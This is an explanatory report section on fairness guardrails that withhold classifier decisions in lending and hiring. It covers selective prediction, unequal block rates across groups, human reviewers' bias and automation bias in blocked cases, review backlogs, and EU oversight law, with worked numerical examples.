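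A second classifier is still useful if it uses the right labels. The bank should record each applicant's decision before and after the change, then count how many go from "lend" to "refuse" or "withheld". It can fit a tree to those cases to see whether they share any features. For retraining, the bank also needs a control, because retraining a network can change decisions even without mitigation. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants lose an approval after retraining on discriminatory cases, but 25 also lose one when the bank retrains on the original data with a different random starting point. Mitigation then probably accounts for about 35 of the 60 losses.

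### Withholding uncertain predictions

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that withhold their least confident predictions. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text where classifiers tend to rely on misleading clues. For example, a classifier meant to detect fluid around the lungs can learn to look for chest tubes, a common treatment for it. It then often misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

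Withholding predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets but often did little for the group with the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier withheld more predictions.

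The explanation depends on how confidence relates to mistakes in each group. Let the margin m be the classifier's confidence if its prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If the classifier withholds every prediction with a confidence below τ, its accuracy on the rest is

P(m ≥ τ) / (P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)).

Suppose the margins in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for group A and −0.25 for group B. Without withholding, the classifier correctly classifies 69% of group A and 40% of group B. With τ = 1, only the more confident predictions remain, and accuracy rises to 82% for group A but falls to 32% for group B. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, withholding more predictions raises accuracy if it starts at 50% or above and lowers it otherwise.

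Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads them evenly across people, regardless of group. The real classifiers did much worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst-performing group. The gap nearly disappeared when they first trained the classifiers to minimise the error of whichever group had the highest error. This training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to.

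These results don't transfer directly to guardrails made from explanation predicates, which block a region whether or not the classifier is confident there. The closest evidence comes from IFAC, whose fairness checks narrowed the gap in false negatives on the income data. IFAC looks for patterns of unfavourable predictions for disadvantaged groups and of favourable predictions for a reference group such as white men. The error rates that Lenders and colleagues report don't show how evenly IFAC withheld predictions across groups.

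### Groups with more blocked decisions

Jones and colleagues leave open for future work whether it is fair to withhold more decisions from some groups than from others. With explanation predicates, this problem arises because features are correlated. The AC2 rule covers people who are not married to a civilian spouse. Young adults are less likely to be married, so the rule probably blocks decisions about them more often, even though age is a protected attribute in this dataset.

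Suppose a bank has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants, and a rule about savings blocks 30% of the women and 10% of the men. The classifier would have approved 150 of the 300 blocked women and 60 of the 100 blocked men:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without the guardrail | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 10 points |
| Approved automatically, among applicants with a decision | 350 of 700 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 10 points |
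| Approved automatically, among all applicants | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 19 points |

The rule treats every woman and her male copy alike, so it passes the test for discriminatory cases. Approval rates among applicants with a decision don't change either. Yet women are three times as likely to have to wait, and the gap in automatic approvals almost doubles. An evaluation that leaves out the blocked applicants would not show either effect.

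*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) proposes a method that lets users choose a block rate for each group and enforces fairness among the remaining predictions. The method withholds more decisions to make the classifier both fair and accurate on the rest.

If the bank in the example applied this idea to explanation predicates and blocked 20% of each group, it would have to let through 100 women who satisfy the rule and block 100 men who do not. The guardrail would then depend on sex, so it could block a man and let his female copy through. The bank would have to choose between equal block rates and equal treatment within pairs, unless it could find rules that both groups satisfy equally often.

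To check for unequal blocking, the bank should run the guardrail on real applications and report the block rate for each group and combination of groups. It should also calculate approval rates with all applicants in the denominator, as in the last row of the table. Block rates for small groups need care because their margins of error are large. If a guardrail blocks 30% of a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about three percentage points, but for a sample of 20 it is about 20 points.

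## Evidence on human review of blocked cases

When a guardrail blocks an application, someone still has to decide it. The HyFair and Remi experiments don't cover that decision. Akash and colleagues count a discriminatory case as removed once the guardrail withholds the classifier's decision. If a loan officer then refuses a woman but would have approved an otherwise identical man, she still faces discrimination, from the officer instead of the classifier.

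The result may depend on whether the officer sees the classifier's prediction. The Remi paper describes this step in two ways. In its algorithm, the guardrail checks the application first, and the classifier never runs on a blocked one. In its discussion section, the classifier predicts first and the guardrail then defers the case to a person, so a bank could show the officer that prediction.

### Reviewers who see a biased recommendation

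*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people correct a biased system. The researchers, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to act as employers or lenders.

The "applicants" were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

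About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had a "generic" AI, and a third had a "fair" AI. The generic AI used gender and nationality in its predictions, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI used neither feature. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this.

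People were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the one that came with a warning, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the recommendations affected who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce the preference for Germans. The paper shows the size of these effects only in charts.

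EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is a fair reading of the results for the generic AI, but an officer who never sees the classifier's prediction is in a position closer to that of the professionals who decided alone. Hiding the prediction would keep the classifier's bias from influencing the officer, but the officer's own preferences would remain. In the experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

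A second experiment found a much stronger influence. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied 528 people who worked with racially biased AI recommendations in a hiring task. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without recommendations, but followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time when it was severely biased. The résumés were AI-generated and the task took place in a laboratory, so the figure may not apply to a bank. Still, both experiments suggest that the bank should hide the prediction from the officer, at least until the officer has decided.

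Evidence from real recruiting is more favourable to human judgment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a recruitment platform: recruiters searching CVs by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results. The study compared lists, so it doesn't show whether a recruiter would treat a woman and an otherwise identical man alike.

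### Reviewers who know that the system withheld its prediction

Hiding a prediction doesn't necessarily make people decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The study is about medical errors, not discrimination, but it directly tests how people respond when told that a system has withheld a prediction.

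Each clinician reviewed nine written cases and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the correct ones. This second group first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

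These are the results for the conditions where the system withheld its prediction, or would have done so:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The increase in missed treatment from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

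Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, and may also have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did show a prediction. The second explanation would not apply to a loan application with only one decision to make. Jabbour and colleagues also cite a conservation study by Bondi and colleagues (2022), in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none of it. Withholding the input reduced the harm from inaccurate AI in that study.

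A loan officer could make a similar mistake by treating a block as a warning about the applicant. The officer would then refuse more people who are creditworthy. If this affected men and women equally, a count of discriminatory cases would not reveal the harm, because both members of each pair would be refused. The clinicians' results suggest that explaining the message may not be enough to prevent this mistake.

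### Showing the reviewer the rule

Neither the HyFair paper nor the Remi paper tests whether reviewers decide more fairly when they see the rule that triggered a block. IFAC's interface was designed for this kind of review, but Lenders and colleagues report no test of it with users. They illustrate it with the case of one of the four white women mentioned earlier, who is married, in her fifties and works in medical services. The reviewer can see that the classifier predicts a low income for everyone in her group but for only 32% of white men with the same degree and working hours. The reviewer can then inspect the people used for situation testing, with any differences from her highlighted in orange.

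The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes close to such a test. Its interface showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so professionals with the generic AI could see it giving men a higher grade for being men. The AI still influenced their choices. But every group that had AI help saw these explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done worse without them.

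*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. DISCERN is more encouraging, since descriptions helped people recognise new examples of a classifier's problem, although recognising a problem is easier than deciding a case fairly.

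HyFair's and Remi's rules also give an officer less information than these explanations do. A rule such as "income above $33,500 and savings of at most $8,500" doesn't mention sex or show which sex the classifier favours. The officer might even take it to mean that low savings make the applicant a bad risk. A bank could test this by giving one group of officers only the blocked application, a second group the application and the rule, and a third group the application and a statement that the classifier's decision changes with the applicant's sex.

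### How much of the reduction survives

In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, a guardrail with a block rate of 20% catches 140 of the 200 discriminatory cases, misses the other 60 and produces 60 false blocks. By the counting method of the HyFair and Remi experiments, this is a 70% reduction in discriminatory cases.

Now let s be the share of the 140 cases in which the officer would also treat the applicant and the counterpart differently. Let t be the same share among the 60 false blocks, where the officer would introduce discrimination that the classifier did not have. The number of people who face discrimination is then

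60 + 140s + 60t.

| Bias reproduced (s) | New bias (t) | Cases left | Actual reduction | Share of reported reduction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 | 70% | 100% |
| 25% | 0% | 95 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 0% | 130 | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 142 | 29% | 41% |
| 90% | 0% | 186 | 7% | 10% |

If the officer is equally biased in both groups, s equals t, and the number of cases left is 60 + 200s. The guardrail then leaves the number of cases unchanged when s equals the guardrail's precision, 70%, and increases it when s is higher. A less precise guardrail therefore requires fairer reviewers. If only 20% of the people it blocks are discriminatory cases, an officer who treats more than 20% of pairs unequally will increase discrimination overall.

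The 90% from the hiring experiment is not an estimate of s, because people would agree with some of an AI's picks even if it had no influence on them, and the experiment measured the effect of visible recommendations. None of these studies measures s for cases that a fairness guardrail has blocked.

The same calculation affects Akash and colleagues' argument that 2.2 to 2.6 prevented unfair decisions offset each of Remi's false blocks on the income networks. The ratio on AC1 is 2.3, but it would fall to about 1.2 if reviewers reproduced half of the discrimination, even if they introduced no new bias.

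### Delay and workload

Blocked applicants also have to wait, while the others get an immediate answer. Suppose the bank gets 1,000 applications a week and blocks 200 of them, and an officer needs 15 minutes to review each blocked one. The reviews take 50 hours a week, but one officer working 40 hours can finish only 160, so the backlog grows by 40 a week. After ten weeks, 400 people are waiting, and a new blocked applicant has to wait two and a half weeks.

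The delay also affects the 60 people whose cases were falsely blocked, though the review does not make their treatment more equal. For someone who needs money to complete a house purchase, even a fair approval could come too late. Neither the HyFair paper nor the Remi paper measures review times or waiting times.

Officers could clear the backlog by spending less time on each case, but this might make their decisions less fair. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* links more deliberation to fairer lists, so a bank that shortens reviews may lose some of the benefit of blocking. Blocked cases may also be harder than average. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of cases at 1.27 on average when the AI had withheld predictions and 1.17 when they worked without AI. This difference is small, but the bank should still measure how long blocked applications take to review instead of assuming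 they take as long as ordinary ones.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision in that case. Sending blocked applications to an officer gives 200 people in the example a human decision, but the other 800 still get an automatic one, so the bank may still have duties to them under Article 22.

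Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override its output. The Act's duties apply in stages, so a bank has to check whether Article 14 applies to its system yet. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive relies on human oversight to address discrimination against people who work through digital platforms.

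*Better Together*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, lists correcting AI bias among the ways human oversight is meant to promote fairness. The Joint Research Centre's results show that letting people override a system doesn't guarantee this. The professionals could reject any recommendation, and those with the generic AI knew that it might lead them to discriminate. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for more guidance on when to override an AI. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the Act to require tests of whether oversight works.

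### Evidence from deployment

The HyFair and Remi papers report experiments on benchmarks, not results from a bank or employer that used the guardrails. IFAC's interface is a prototype for one income-prediction task, where reviewers can view withheld predictions but not change them. Evidence from real decisions is hard to obtain. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the experiment with biased hiring recommendations, told the University of Washington that access to real-world hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

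A bank could still measure its own reviewers' bias before relying on them. It could take past applications that match the rules, make a male and a female version of each, and show each officer one version at random. If officers approve 62% of the male versions and 54% of the female ones, sex affects the decision in at least 8% of the files, apart from sampling error. In the example with 200 blocked applicants, at least 16 decisions would be unequal after review. At least 76 discriminatory cases would remain instead of 60, so the true reduction would be at most 62%.
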